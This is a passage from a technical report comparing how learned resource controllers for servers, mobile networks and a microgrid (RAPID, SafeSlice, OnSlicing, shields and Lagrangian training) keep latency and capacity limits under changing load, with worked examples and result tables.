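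One cause was using latency as the warning signal. A request's latency is unknown until the request finishes. After the load rose by half, measured 99th-percentile latency showed no obvious increase for the first second and took 3.3 seconds to settle. Incoming network traffic, which Nodens measures instead, gave a stable reading within a second. The other cause was that an overloaded service holds back requests meant for the services behind it. Those services seem to need less capacity than they soon will, so a controller that allocates capacity by current load corrects them one after another. When Shi and colleagues switched off the part of Nodens that allows for this, recovery took 2.6 times as long. *Fast and Efficient Scaling for Microservices with SurgeGuard* also attributes poor allocation under varying load to slow detection of violations.

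### How RAPID decides every 0.2 seconds

Shortening the control interval doesn't help if the controller has to wait several seconds for a reliable latency reading. RAPID replaces most of those readings with predictions.

It first tries about 20 allocations, concentrating on those most likely to affect competition for resources. For each one, it records the processor's event counters and the resulting latency.

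It trains a predictor on these samples to estimate the main service's longer-term latency from nine of that service's counters. The predictor needs no counters from the background jobs, because their interference affects the main service's counters. Penney and colleagues chose support vector regression, which can fit a smooth curve to a few points. In 25 trials with 20 random samples each, its average error was 33 milliseconds, compared with 45 for a neural network. Boosted decision trees had an average error of 32 milliseconds but produced about 1.4 times as many false negatives as support vector regression.

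The third step corrects the predictor's bias. Let $P$ be a new prediction, $m_{10}$ and $m_{90}$ the 10th and 90th percentiles of the latencies measured over the past few seconds (five, for example), and $p_{90}$ the 90th percentile of the predictions for the same period. The corrected prediction is

$$\hat P = m_{10} + \frac{P - m_{10}}{1 + \alpha\left(\dfrac{p_{90}}{m_{90}} - 1\right)} .$$

Suppose the raw prediction is 12 ms, $m_{10}$ is 6, $m_{90}$ is 10 and $p_{90}$ is 15. The predictor has been overestimating high latencies by 50%. With $\alpha = 0.8$, the corrected value is 6 + 6/1.4 ≈ 10.3 ms. Penney and colleagues found that $\alpha$ between 0.7 and 0.9 worked well. They keep it below 1 because a controller that reacts to a prediction of high latency often prevents that latency, so part of the gap between predictions and measurements is not an error.

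RAPID then chooses an allocation, and the next prediction determines the reward for that choice. RAPID can therefore learn from 25 decisions in the time a controller with a five-second interval learns from one. The predictor takes about 0.2 ms per decision and the policy 1.5 ms, and together they use 0.85% of one processor core. RAPID keeps retraining the predictor in the background on new latency averages.

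Finally, RAPID has to keep trying alternatives without causing severe violations. For each resource, it usually takes the setting with the highest estimated reward. With probability $\varepsilon/2$ it moves one step in the riskier direction, and with the same probability it moves any number of steps in the safer direction. If $\varepsilon$ were 0.1, it would take a risky step for each resource about once every four seconds. Limiting risky moves to one step reduces the danger from performance cliffs, but a single step can still cross one, and RAPID then depends on leaving the bad setting quickly.

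### RAPID's results

Penney and colleagues tested RAPID on a real server with four main services: image classification, recommendation, the Nginx web server, and Redis. Each ran beside nine background programs, such as a compiler and a fluid-dynamics simulation. Redis received 65,000 requests per second in the tests with steady demand and between 55,000 and 110,000 in the tests with varying demand. In all tests, including the steady ones, the background programs switched between 3 and 12 active threads about once a minute.

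RAPID was compared with the slower conventional learned controller, which relied on measured latency but otherwise had the same network design, state, actions and reward. It was also compared with a PID controller, which adjusts a setting according to the current error, the accumulated past error and how fast the error is changing. The PID controller made a decision every 0.2 seconds, like RAPID, but it adjusted only memory bandwidth, to keep the number of instructions completed per processor cycle at a fixed level.

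The table shows the weighted QoS violation percent (the average overshoot, counting compliant intervals as zero) and the speed of the background programs relative to their speed under the conventional learned controller.

| Controller | Violation, steady demand | Violation, varying demand | Background speed, steady | Background speed, varying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional learned | 0.033% | 0.740% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
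| PID | 0.000% | 0.277% | 1.19 | 1.02 |
| RAPID | 0.000% | 0.031% | 1.43 | 1.21 |

Under varying demand, RAPID's violations were 96% lower than the conventional learned controller's and 89% lower than PID's, and it also got the most background work done. The results for individual services are less uniform:

| Controller, varying demand | Image classification | Recommendation | Nginx | Redis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
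| Conventional learned | 0.097% | 0.134% | 1.392% | 1.319% |
| PID | 0.099% | 0.662% | 0.029% | 0.316% |
| RAPID | 0.000% | 0.000% | 0.101% | 0.022% |

On Nginx, PID had less than a third of RAPID's violations, though background programs ran a quarter slower under it. PID did much worse on recommendation. It had set its target level under the demand in the first 40 seconds and kept that level when demand changed. A controller without a learned policy can therefore also fail because conditions have changed since it was calibrated.

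### Whether speed made the difference

Penney and colleagues blame unseen states for the conventional controller's increase and attribute RAPID's low figure to quick detection and correction. They argue that a shorter interval reduces both the length and the height of a violation, and therefore the integral of overshoot over time. This argument depends on both controllers following the same policy, but RAPID gave more to the background jobs, using some of the benefit of its speed for extra work.

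Based on the queueing example, the same change of interval could reduce total overshoot by up to 625-fold, but the measured reduction was about 24-fold. Faster decisions evidently did not remove every cause of overshoot.

Faster correction is only one of three possible reasons for RAPID's advantage. The second is faster learning. Under steady demand, many of the conventional controller's violations occurred near the start of training, before it had much experience. The third is better information, and the results for PID suggest that this matters a great deal. PID made decisions as often as RAPID, yet its violations under varying demand were nine times as high. When Penney and colleagues left RAPID only one counter, instructions per cycle, and kept the decision interval the same, its weighted violation rose 5.9-fold. If that factor applies to the tests with varying demand, the figure would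 be about 0.18%, much closer to PID's 0.277% than to the 0.031% RAPID achieved with all its counters.

Two other ablations (tests with one component removed or replaced) had smaller effects. Giving the conventional controller RAPID's guided choice of first samples helped only modestly and left its violations about ten times as high as RAPID's. Removing the bias correction mainly slowed background jobs, by 5% on average and 10% with Redis, because RAPID throttled them unnecessarily.

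Penney and colleagues do not report a test in which RAPID keeps its predictor but makes only one decision every five seconds, which would show how much its speed contributes. Speeding up the conventional controller instead would be unfair, because it relies on measured latency, which is too noisy over such short periods. They note that OLPart, another learning controller that relies on measured latency, performs worse when its interval drops below two seconds.

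The statistical evidence is also weakest for the varying-demand tests, which matter most. Penney and colleagues ran the steady-demand tests three times and give confidence intervals for the averages. They give none for the varying-demand tests, so the variation between runs is unknown. No independent group appears to have repeated the experiment.

The state may also be new to the predictor, in which case deciding every 0.2 seconds may not help. Suppose a new kind of request pushes latency to 15–16 ms against a target of 10 ms, while the counters look ordinary and the predictor returns 8 ms. RAPID would reward the policy for the allocation that is causing the violation. After five seconds, $m_{10}$ is 15, $m_{90}$ is 16 and $p_{90}$ is 8. With $\alpha = 0.8$, the bias formula gives 15 − 7/0.6 ≈ 3.3 ms, which is further from the measured latency than the raw prediction. Unless the program has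 a safeguard that the paper leaves out, the error will last until retraining on measured latencies corrects the predictor, so the delay $d$ is again at least several seconds.

A cleaner test of delay comes from mobile networks. Ko, Ghosh and colleagues (2023), in *EdgeRIC*, describe a controller that sits beside a base station and can run a learned policy within each one-millisecond transmission slot. In an emulated network with two phones, they ran the same scheduling rules with and without an artificial delay:

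| Rule for dividing radio capacity | No added delay | 15 ms | 30 ms |
|---|---|---|---|
| By current signal quality | 32.6 Mbps | 24.2 | 18.0 |
| By signal quality relative to the phone's average | 30.7 | 25.7 | 21.9 |
| By signal quality times backlog | 30.0 | 23.3 | 20.9 |

When nothing else changed, a delay of 30 ms reduced throughput by 29–45%. The experiment did not measure missed targets. Radio conditions can change within milliseconds, but 30 ms would matter much less on a server whose load changes over several seconds.

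### When new capacity takes a minute to arrive

RAPID can act quickly because memory bandwidth and clock frequency are settings on a machine that is already running. But these settings only redistribute the machine's existing resources. If the main service has all of them and still misses its target, the operator needs another server, and that server's startup time becomes part of $d$.

If starting a server takes 60 seconds, shortening the control interval from 5 seconds to 0.2 reduces the worst-case delay only from 65 seconds to 60.2. In the queueing example, the time behind then falls by 7% and the total waiting time by 14%. Without the startup delay, they would fall 25-fold and 625-fold.

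Dehigama, Jesalpura and colleagues (2026), in *Reconciling Strict SLOs with Low Cost under Fine-Grained Load Fluctuations*, found that load can change much faster than this. In an hour of recorded Twitter traffic, the average load over a minute stayed within 7.2% of the overall mean, but the load in single seconds deviated by up to 50%. A new virtual machine often takes a minute or more to start, by which time such a burst is over. When they ran a service with 11 copies, enough for the average load, 40% of requests missed the target. With 16 copies, almost none did, but processor use fell from 90% to 60%.

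The Spandana system redirects requests instead of waiting for new machines. A small program beside each copy of the service estimates from the current queue whether an arriving request can finish in time. If it can't, the program forwards the request to a serverless platform, which starts extra capacity in a few hundred milliseconds and charges only for what it runs. Running everything there would have cost about three times as much as using virtual machines. Spandana sent only the overflow there and met its latency targets at 14–36% lower cost than the Kubernetes autoscaler. This approach works only for services that can run on a serverless platform.

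Another option is to allocate extra capacity as soon as load leaves the predicted range. Meng, Tong and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Level ML Based Burst-Aware Autoscaling for SLO Assurance and Cost Efficiency*, treat any such load as a burst. During a burst, their autoscaler deliberately overestimates the load and allocates capacity to match the estimate. Reinforcement learning makes fine corrections only at other times, so the learned policy does not affect allocation when the load is least familiar. Across ten real workloads, the whole system had 57% fewer violations on average than other well-known methods and cost 10% less. These averages do not separate the effect of limiting reinforcement learning to non-burst periods from that of better load forecasts.

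### Damage that a later correction cannot undo

A queue can recover because delayed requests still get answers, but a dropped packet is lost unless the sender transmits it again. At the broadband gateway described earlier, Penney and colleagues recorded a loss of 25,779 packets per second just beyond a cliff. At that rate, the gateway would lose about 5,200 packets in 0.2 seconds, roughly as many as it would lose in 20 seconds at 250 packets per second, the threshold in their prediction tests. In five seconds, it would lose about 129,000. Shortening the time spent beyond the cliff reduces the loss only in proportion to $d$, not to its square.

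Some deadlines are also shorter than any practical control interval. *Delay-Aware Reinforcement Learning for O-RAN Control under Stochastic Reward Feedback* (Wu, Farooq and colleagues, 2026) simulated a mobile network in which one class of traffic had to arrive within 1 ms, while the controller acted every 200 ms. The next decision comes too late to help packets that have already missed such a deadline, so the controller can protect them only by avoiding the bad allocation in the first place.

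An overload can also keep itself going. In the queueing example, the backlog clears because the corrected allocation has 100 requests per second to spare. If waiting programs time out and resend more than 100 requests per second, the backlog grows even after the correction. Engineers call a system metastable if it can stay overloaded after the original cause has gone. *When Cache Pressure Becomes a Trap (2026)* studies this in servers that run AI agents. Each existing system in the comparison lost at least 51% of its useful output in at least one of six surge scenarios. A quick correction is especially valuable here because it may come before the first timeouts. A late correction has to be much larger, or the operator has to turn requests away until the backlog has gone.

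### Acting faster than the system responds

A controller that makes decisions faster than its actions take effect tends to repeat an action before it can observe the result. If an extra processor core takes two seconds to reduce latency, and the controller adds one every 0.2 seconds while latency is above target, it will add ten before the first has any effect, even if two were enough. When latency then drops far below the target, it may remove too many in the same way. The threshold rule that swung between extremes in the tests by Khilji and colleagues had the same problem with ten-second-old readings.

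For a controller that is still learning, late effects also corrupt the training data. When Wu and colleagues cut a device's radio allocation to zero on a laboratory network, its data rate dropped only after a delay of varying length. A learner that ignores this delay credits each result to the wrong action. The researchers added a neural network that estimates the current delay from past ones, and used the estimate to assign each reward to the action that probably caused it. In simulations with delays modelled on the laboratory measurements, this reduced latency violations by up to 25% and made training more stable. RAPID's predictions avoid the wait for latency readings, but a cache still takes time to refill after a change in allocation, so the counters may partly reflect earlier allocations.

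Learned controllers that act on fast settings can also oscillate. *K8S Power Irrigation (2026)* tested two controllers for processor frequency while other programs competed for memory bandwidth. A single learned policy produced sharp swings in frequency and bursts of power use. A two-level version followed the best possible settings more closely.

Engineers usually prevent such swings by limiting how often or how far a controller can move. *Predictable LLM Serving on GPU Clusters (2025)* describes a controller for graphics processors that reads latency every one to five seconds and waits after each action before taking another. The wait makes sense for larger actions, such as moving a customer's work to different hardware, but it delays the correction if the first action was wrong.

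*GreenLLM (2025)* limits the size of each step instead. It adjusts a GPU's clock frequency every 20 ms to keep the time between a language model's output tokens within 100 ms. It raises the frequency by 15 MHz if the 95th percentile of that time is above 100 ms, lowers it by 15 MHz if the percentile is below 65 ms, and otherwise leaves it unchanged. A slower loop moves the permitted frequency range every six seconds. *Autothrottle (2022)* similarly splits control between two levels for applications made of many services. A learned controller sets performance targets for the whole application, and simple local controllers adjust each service to meet them.

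With two levels, the fast local rule responds to what it measures, so it can weaken the effect of a bad decision by the learned part before it reaches the hardware. This design also limits the speed of recovery. GreenLLM raises the frequency by 15 MHz every 20 ms, so an increase of 600 MHz takes 0.8 seconds, four times RAPID's control interval.

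## Checking and changing actions before they are applied

Even a correction after 0.2 seconds comes after the bad action has taken effect. A controller can instead check each action beforehand and change it if a model predicts a missed target. The policy continues to choose actions, whereas *OnSlicing*'s switching rule hands a slice to the fallback for the rest of the day. The size of the change also depends on the prediction, whereas REGUARD's override rules move Sage's action by a fixed step. But the model that the check relies on may fail in the same unseen states as the policy.

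### The smallest change that passes the check

Action projection replaces a proposed action with the nearest one that a model predicts is safe. In *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*, Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) developed a simple version for physical systems such as data-centre cooling, where temperatures must always stay below a limit.

Let $c$ be the current value of the constrained quantity, $C$ its limit and $\mu$ the action that the policy proposes. A small neural network, trained on logged data, reads the state and outputs a vector $g$, which says how strongly each part of the action affects the quantity. The predicted next value under action $a$ is then

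$$c + g^\top a .$$

This is linear in the action, although $g$ can depend on the state in complicated ways. The safety layer, a calculation that follows the policy network, solves

$$\min_a\ \tfrac12\lVert a-\mu\rVert^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad c + g^\top a \le C .$$

If $\mu$ already meets the constraint, it stays as it is. Otherwise the nearest permitted action lies exactly on the limit. To find it, add the constraint to the objective with a multiplier $\lambda \ge 0$:

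$$L(a,\lambda) = \tfrac12\lVert a-\mu\rVert^2 + \lambda\,(c + g^\top a - C).$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $a$ to zero gives $a = \mu - \lambda g$. Substituting this into $c + g^\top a = C$ gives $c + g^\top\mu - \lambda\, g^\top g = C$, and therefore

$$\lambda^* = \max\left(0,\ \frac{c + g^\top\mu - C}{g^\top g}\right), \qquad a^* = \mu - \lambda^* g .$$

The numerator is the predicted overshoot. The correction takes a few multiplications, so it adds almost no time to each decision. With several constraints, Dalal and colleagues calculate a multiplier for each and apply only the largest. This gives the right answer if a permitted action exists and at most one constraint is active (limiting the action) at a time.

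Suppose latency is 96 ms, the target is 100 ms, and the model predicts that each added core saves 4 ms. The policy proposes removing three cores, so $c = 96$, $C = 100$, $g = -4$ and $\mu = -3$. The predicted latency is 108 ms, which is 8 ms over the target. The multiplier is 8/16 = 0.5, and the corrected action is −3 + 0.5 × 4 = −1. The controller therefore removes one core instead of three, for a predicted latency of 100 ms.

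### When the prediction is wrong

Now suppose that each core removed actually adds 12 ms of latency in this state, which was absent from the model's training data. Removing one core raises latency to 108 ms, even though that action passed the check. The check still limited the increase, since removing all three cores would have raised latency to 132 ms.

Later checks don't necessarily repair the damage. Suppose that load is steady, the policy keeps proposing to remove three cores, and nobody updates the model:

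| Latency before | Action after the check | Predicted latency | Actual latency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 96 ms | Remove 1 core | 100 ms | 108 ms |
| 108 ms | Add 2 | 100 ms | 84 ms |
| 84 ms | Remove 3 | 96 ms | 120 ms |
| 120 ms | Add 5 | 100 ms | 60 ms |
| 60 ms | Remove 3 | 72 ms | 96 ms |

After five intervals, the latency and core count return to their starting values, and the cycle repeats. Every action passes the check, but the service misses its target in two of every five intervals.

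A margin helps if it is large enough. To allow for an error of 8 ms on one core, the operator would lower the limit in the check from 100 to 92 ms. The layer would then replace the original proposal with adding a core. However, the lower limit would also lead to the use of extra cores in states where the model was right.

Linear models are particularly unreliable near a cliff. At the broadband gateway described earlier, a linear model fitted to the last step before the cliff would predict a loss of 495 packets per second after the next step, but the measured loss was 25,779.

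Dalal and colleagues explicitly rely on physical systems being smooth. They tested four simulated tasks in which a policy had to steer a ball or a spaceship without leaving a bounded area. For each task they trained the model on 1,000 episodes of random actions, then trained the policy with the safety layer in place. They also tightened the limits so that the layer would intervene a little way from the walls. None of the ten training runs per task had a violation. When they used a penalty in the reward instead, a substantial share of episodes ended in a violation at all six margins they tried. But the laws of motion were the same when they collected the data and when they ran the policy, so the results do not show what the layer would do after a change in the system.

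When they repeated a single random action throughout each episode, the model predicted more accurately but made a worse safety layer than when they changed the action at every step. Low prediction error is therefore weak evidence that a check will work. By the same reasoning, training such a model on logs from a service that nearly always ran on six cores would give it little information about running the service on three, which the check needs.

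### SafeSlice: new traffic and a new latency limit

Nagib, Abou-Zeid and Hassanein (2025), in *SafeSlice*, applied projection to mobile networks. Every 100 ms, their controller divides a base station's bandwidth among video, voice and virtual-reality (VR) gaming. It separately handles two latency limits for VR users, one on the long-run average and one on every interval.

The reward deals with the long-run limit. Half of its weight is on saving bandwidth and half on latency. For each service, the latency part is proportional to

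$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{\,k(\ell - \epsilon)}},$$

where $\ell$ is the average latency in the last interval, $\epsilon$ the limit and $k$ the steepness. With a limit of 10 ms and $k = 1$ per millisecond, the value is 0.88 at 8 ms, 0.5 at 10 ms and 0.12 at 12 ms. The reward therefore starts to fall before latency reaches the limit.

The limit on each interval has its own check. A set of boosted decision trees predicts latency from the state, the proposed division of bandwidth and the previous latency. If the prediction exceeds the limit, the controller searches a list of possible divisions and takes the one nearest to the proposal among those the model predicts to be safe. Dalal and colleagues could calculate the answer from a linear formula, but decision trees do not provide one, so this controller has to search.

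Nagib and colleagues compared this with two other learned controllers. One used A2C, a standard learning algorithm, with the same reward but no check. The other, SAC-Lagrangian, learned to save bandwidth under a separate latency penalty that adjusted during training. All three had trained with a VR latency limit of 10 ms. The four test categories combined familiar or changed traffic with either the original limit or a tighter one of 5 ms.

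| Controller | Familiar traffic and limit | Changed traffic, same limit | Tighter limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A2C with the same reward | Breaks the long-run limit | Breaks the long-run limit | Breaks the long-run limit |
| SAC-Lagrangian | Performs well | Struggles, as its policy network becomes inaccurate | Struggles |
| *SafeSlice* | Few violations | Few violations | Low rate, but relatively worse |

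SAC-Lagrangian had the prediction failure under unseen traffic. The limit had not changed, but the controller relied on what its policy network had learned, and the network made wrong choices for the new traffic. *SafeSlice* kept its violation rate low under unseen traffic but was weaker when the limit was tightened.

In one respect, *SafeSlice* should adapt easily to a new limit, because its check compares the cost model's predicted latency with whatever limit the operator sets. The new limit takes effect at the next decision, whereas RAPID has to learn a new target from its rewards. But the cost model's typical error was 4.42 ms on latencies between 0 and 50 ms, nearly as large as the new limit. If errors were normally distributed with that spread, an action with a predicted latency of 1 ms would break a 10 ms limit 2% of the time and a 5 ms limit 18% of the time. The real errors are probably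 smaller at low latencies. Nagib and colleagues also suggest that greater sensitivity to error is the likely reason, along with gaps in the training data.

They report up to 93% fewer violations of the limit on each interval, up to 83% lower average latency and up to 22% lower bandwidth use than the baselines. These are best cases and don't all refer to the same baseline. A2C without a check used the least bandwidth, so the bandwidth saving must be relative to SAC-Lagrangian. The comparison with A2C is the most informative because A2C had the same reward. The check kept the long-run average within its limit, while the reward alone did not achieve even that.

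Traffic that was new to a policy may still have been familiar to the cost model, because Nagib and colleagues trained that model on a sweep of traffic levels and bandwidth divisions. Their latency results also cover only VR users, so they do not show whether protecting those users slowed down video or voice.

### How meeting one limit can break another

*OnSlicing* gives each network slice its own learned controller. The slices share limited resources such as bandwidth, but the controllers do not know what the others request, so their combined requests can exceed what the network has.

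When requests exceed capacity, the usual remedy is to scale them all down. Suppose the capacity is 90 units. Slice A requests 50 and needs at least 45 to meet its latency target, while slice B requests 60 and needs at least 30. Scaling both requests by 90/110 gives A about 41 units and B about 49, so A misses its target. Projecting onto the capacity limit has the same problem, because the nearest point takes 10 units from each slice and leaves A with 40. Both targets could have been met, since together they require only 75 units. The two methods miss this because they enforce only the capacity limit, not the latency targets.

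*OnSlicing* adds a learned action modifier to each slice. It looks for an allocation $\hat a$ that minimizes

$$\lVert \hat a - a\rVert^2 + \sum_k \beta^k \hat a^k + c(s, \hat a),$$

where $a$ is the original request, $c$ the predicted shortfall in the slice's performance and $\beta^k$ a price for resource $k$. The manager of each resource updates its price by

$$\beta^k \leftarrow \max\Bigl(0,\ \beta^k + \epsilon\,\bigl(\textstyle\sum_i \hat a_i^k - L^k\bigr)\Bigr),$$

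where $L^k$ is the capacity. The price rises for as long as the slices together ask for too much. In the example, a slice with no risk of a shortfall gives up half a unit for each unit of price. Slice A stops at 45 if the shortfall term rises steeply enough below that. At a price of 30, slice B has come down to 45 as well, and the total is 90.

The developers compared the two methods on their laboratory network, and also tested the modifier with random noise added to its output:

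| Method | Resource use | Violations |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling down | 18.2 ± 0.50% | 3.66 ± 2.49% |
| Learned modifier | 20.2 ± 0.23% | 0.00 ± 0.00% |
| Learned modifier with noise | 23.8 ± 1.56% | 2.57 ± 1.66% |

The modifier used about two percentage points more of the network's resources and needed fewer than two rounds of messages per decision on average. The noise removed most of its advantage. Violations, at 2.57%, were still lower than with scaling down, but the spreads overlap widely. The modifier is itself a neural network trained on logged states, so an unseen state could cause similar errors.

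If slice A needed 55 units and slice B 45, no modifier could divide 90 units to satisfy both. Zhang, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Differentiable Policy Transport over Multi-Layer Network Feasibility Geometry*, project an action onto many limits at once, including capacity, interference and delay. Their proof that the result always complies assumes that every state has at least one compliant action, which may be dropping traffic or doing nothing. Rounding can also make a projected action non-compliant. If the projection gives 5.5 cores but the server allocates only whole cores, rounding down may break the latency limit again. Zhang and colleagues therefore claim exact compliance only for the action that remains after rounding or repair.

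### Shields built from known rules

Some limits need no learned model, because engineers already know the rule. A shield checks each action against such rules or a known model of the system, and replaces any action that fails the check.

In *A Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning Framework for Reliable Wireless Autonomy*, Ibrahim and Nordin (2026) simulated 30 devices sharing four radio channels. A graph records which pairs of devices would interfere with each other. If the policy selects a group that contains such a pair, a shield picks out a subset without conflicts. Only conflict-free groups transmit, but the shield intervened in 900 to 1,000 of every 1,000 time slots.

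The policy seems to have learned very little about interference. About 34% of device pairs conflict, so a random group of four has a conflict with probability 1 − 0.66⁶, or about 92%, which is in the same range as the policy's conflict rate. A version that corrected conflicts served 2,300–2,700 packets per episode, against about 4,000 without any check. Another version, which also had a strict budget for corrections and allowed only one device to transmit once the budget ran low, served about 1,000. Ibrahim and Nordin chose the budget to stress the mechanism, and the system would serve more packets with a looser one.

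A controller can obey a rule and still miss its target. In *FAROS*, Eftekhari, Mortazavi and colleagues (2026) simulated a controller for radio slices with a shield that forbids cutting resources when the forecast is poor or a risk score is high. The shield reduced forbidden cuts from 6.67% of risky states to none, a result they describe as "Predicate compliance, not formal safety". Service quality still recovered within ten steps in only 80.87% of the cases that started out risky, up from 65.5% without the shield. Adding a step that compares the remaining options raised this to 90.56%. A fixed rule with no learning reached 97.57%, though its thresholds matched those of the simulator.

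A shield can also lead the policy behind it into unfamiliar states. In the same results, the policies proposed forbidden cuts in 22% of all decisions with the shield on, far more often than when they ran alone. The policies had not changed, so the corrections must have led them into different states, where they made worse proposals.

### Shielded controller units

Writing one shield for a large system is difficult because changing an action to satisfy one rule may break others. *Shielded Controller Units for RL with Operational Constraints Applied to Remote Microgrids* (Nekoei, Blondin-Massé and colleagues, 2026) divides the job among units, each responsible for a few rules. The paper simulates the power supply of a remote village with a wind turbine, a battery and two fuel generators, where supply has to match demand in every one-minute step.

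The units form a hierarchy:

- Each device has a unit for its own rules. The battery has to stay between 10% and 90% charged, and a generator has to run for at least 30 minutes once it has started.
- A unit above the two generators makes them share the load equally and start in a fixed order.
- The top unit balances supply and demand, using wind before fuel.

Every unit contains a digital twin, a simulation of the equipment below it that includes the lower units' rules. The top unit can therefore predict when a generator will reject a command and plan around it. This addresses the problem in *OnSlicing*, where scaling actions down ignored what the slices needed.

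The hardest rule is to avoid future shortages. A generator that is cooling down or warming up can be unavailable for up to eight minutes, so the top unit simulates the next nine minutes before carrying out a command to start or stop one. The simulation assumes that the unit will try to start generators from the next minute on. It covers two scenarios. In the worse one, demand rises towards its historical maximum and wind falls towards its historical minimum, each at its fastest recorded rate, while the battery discharges as fast as it can. The other holds demand and wind constant but forbids the use of emergency reserves. If either scenario ends in a shortage, the unit replaces the command with the most similar one that avoids the shortage.

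Suppose the battery is nearly empty, both generators are running and the policy chooses to stop one. If demand could reach its recorded maximum of 540 kW and the wind could stop within the time a stopped generator needs to warm up, the remaining generator's emergency limit of 440 kW would leave the village 100 kW short. The unit therefore keeps both generators on. An autoscaler could use the same test before removing a replica, with the replica's start-up time in place of the generator's warm-up.

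Nekoei and colleagues tested the system on 100 simulated days with recorded demand and wind. It violated no constraints and used 24% less fuel than the rules now used in industry, with similar battery wear. Some controllers needed the check on future minutes to avoid shortages. Without it, a controller that always tried to switch the generators off caused many shortages. A policy trained with a penalty for shortages still caused some, and used more fuel. SAC-Lagrangian avoided shortages without the check but also used more fuel. The industrial rules did not need the check either.

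The best policy was trained with the shield and without a penalty for the shield's interventions. Adding that penalty made the policy worse, because it learned to keep generators running longer than necessary. Without the penalty, however, the policy has little reason to learn to avoid shortages by itself, so it matters even more that the shield's assumptions hold.

### Which guarantees survive a change in conditions

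A limit on the allocation itself still holds when traffic changes. Checking that the slices' shares add up to no more than the capacity, or that at least five replicas are running, takes only arithmetic on the action. The guarantee fails only if the figures in the rule are out of date, for example because a server has broken down. The interference graph is also unaffected by new traffic, but it becomes wrong when devices move.

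A guarantee about latency depends on how the system responds, so it may no longer hold if the system changes. In *Constraint-Aware Deep Reinforcement Learning for End-to-End Resource Orchestration in Mobile Networks*, Liu, Choi and Han (2021) trained a policy in a simulator, where about 90% of latencies were below 0.73 seconds. When they ran the same policy on a real test network, only 62% were. Their remedy includes a neural-network layer that keeps allocations within capacity. The capacity limit is the same in the simulator and on the test network, but a check based on the simulator's latencies would have been wrong on the test network.

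The microgrid's guarantee against shortages holds for any forecast error because the top unit uses historical extremes instead of forecasts. If demand rises faster than it ever has, or a new building pushes it to 600 kW, the simulation no longer covers the worst case. All the data come from one year, so if the extremes come from the same records, no test day could have exceeded them. The guarantee also assumes accurate digital twins and correct rules in every unit. In the experiment, the twins received exact readings from a simulated system, so the experiment did not test the effect of errors in the twins.

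Learned models can support only weaker guarantees. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) proves that a shield with a learned model keeps the system safe with a stated probability, provided that the model's error estimates are accurate and that small changes in state or action have proportionately small effects. The error estimates may be inaccurate in unseen states. A cliff like the gateway's makes the second condition almost useless, because the condition would have to allow a small change to have an enormous effect.

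A shield can also adjust its model while it runs. *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* (2025) describes a shield that infers changed properties of a system from recent behaviour and blocks actions when the prediction is too uncertain. It consistently reduced violations in simulated tests outside the training conditions. Its guarantee limits the average rate of violations, but the limit becomes weaker as the model's prediction error grows.

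An operator can measure that error during operation by comparing each check's prediction with what happens in the next interval. In the example with the cores, the first correction already reveals the problem, because the model predicted that latency would rise by 4 ms and it rose by 12 ms.

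## Training for a wider range of conditions and retraining after a shift

Fallbacks, fast correction and action checks contain a policy's bad decisions without changing the policy. An operator can also improve the policy by training it on a wider range of conditions before deployment or by retraining it after conditions change.

### Putting a price on violations

Constrained training looks for the policy $\pi$ with the highest expected reward among those that keep an expected cost within a limit:

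$$\max_\pi\ J(\pi) \quad\text{subject to}\quad J_c(\pi) \le d .$$

Here $J_c$ might be the share of intervals that miss the target, and $d$ might be 1%. The usual method turns the limit into a price per violation, the Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$. Training alternates between improving the policy for the score $J(\pi) - \lambda J_c(\pi)$ and updating the price:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\bigl(0,\ \lambda + \eta\,(J_c(\pi) - d)\bigr).$$

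The penalty factor that Zhang and colleagues use for medical supplies follows the same rule. *Risk-Aware Safe Hierarchical Learning for Robust eMBB-URLLC Resource Allocation in O-RAN* (Hussain, Gurer and colleagues, 2026) also uses this rule, in a simulated mobile network where urgent packets had to arrive within 5 ms. The multiplier starts at 5, with a step size of 10 and a training limit of 2% late packets. If 5% of packets are late, the multiplier rises to 5 + 10 × (0.05 − 0.02) = 5.3.

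The penalty $\lambda$ settles where training meets the limit on average, but an individual policy can still exceed it. In the example at the start of the report, an aggressive policy earned 3.3 over ten steps with one missed target, and a cautious one earned 3.0 with none. Suppose the limit is 1%, $\lambda$ starts at zero and $\eta$ is 1. The aggressive policy misses 10% of steps, so $\lambda$ rises by 0.09 per round. After four rounds it is 0.36, which cuts the aggressive policy's total to 2.94 and makes the cautious policy better. $\lambda$ then falls by 0.01 per round until the aggressive policy is better again. In the long run, training uses the aggressive policy in one round out of ten, and the average miss rate is exactly 1%. But the operator deploys the policy from a single round, and if that is the aggressive one, it will miss its target ten times as often as the limit allows. Neural-network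 policies change more gradually, but it still makes sense to measure the final policy's violation rate separately.

Hussain and colleagues left a margin by training towards 2% when their actual target was 5%. On average, 1.35% of urgent packets were late, compared with 3.73% for two fixed schedulers. Their controller also had an action check, so the multiplier alone does not explain the result. They trained the competing methods from scratch at each operating point, so the comparison does not test performance in unfamiliar conditions.

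### Why the limit does not carry over

If state $s$ makes up a share $p(s)$ of intervals and the policy misses its target in a share $m(s)$ of them, the overall violation frequency is $\sum_s p(s)\,m(s)$. Suppose that in training 98% of intervals have ordinary load, with a miss rate of 0.2%, and 2% are surges, with a miss rate of 40%. The overall frequency is 0.196% + 0.8% = 0.996%, just under a limit of 1%. If surges later make up 20% of intervals, the same policy misses its target in 8.2% of all intervals.

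This pattern arises because the penalty for a violation is the same in every state, so the policy accepts violations where avoiding them would reduce reward the most, often during surges. For a state that never occurred in training, $p(s)$ was zero, so even a miss rate of 100% there would not have counted toward the limit.

A constrained policy may still generalize well. *SliceFed* (2026) describes a policy for dividing radio spectrum that was trained with Lagrange multipliers. It kept violations near zero as the load of urgent traffic rose from 2 to 6 packets per slot, though it earned a lower reward than a baseline that ignored the limits and split the spectrum equally. The paper calls this result a hard guarantee, but the tests are evidence only about the loads they covered. By contrast, the Lagrangian controller in the *SafeSlice* tests did poorly once the traffic changed.

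### Randomizing the training conditions

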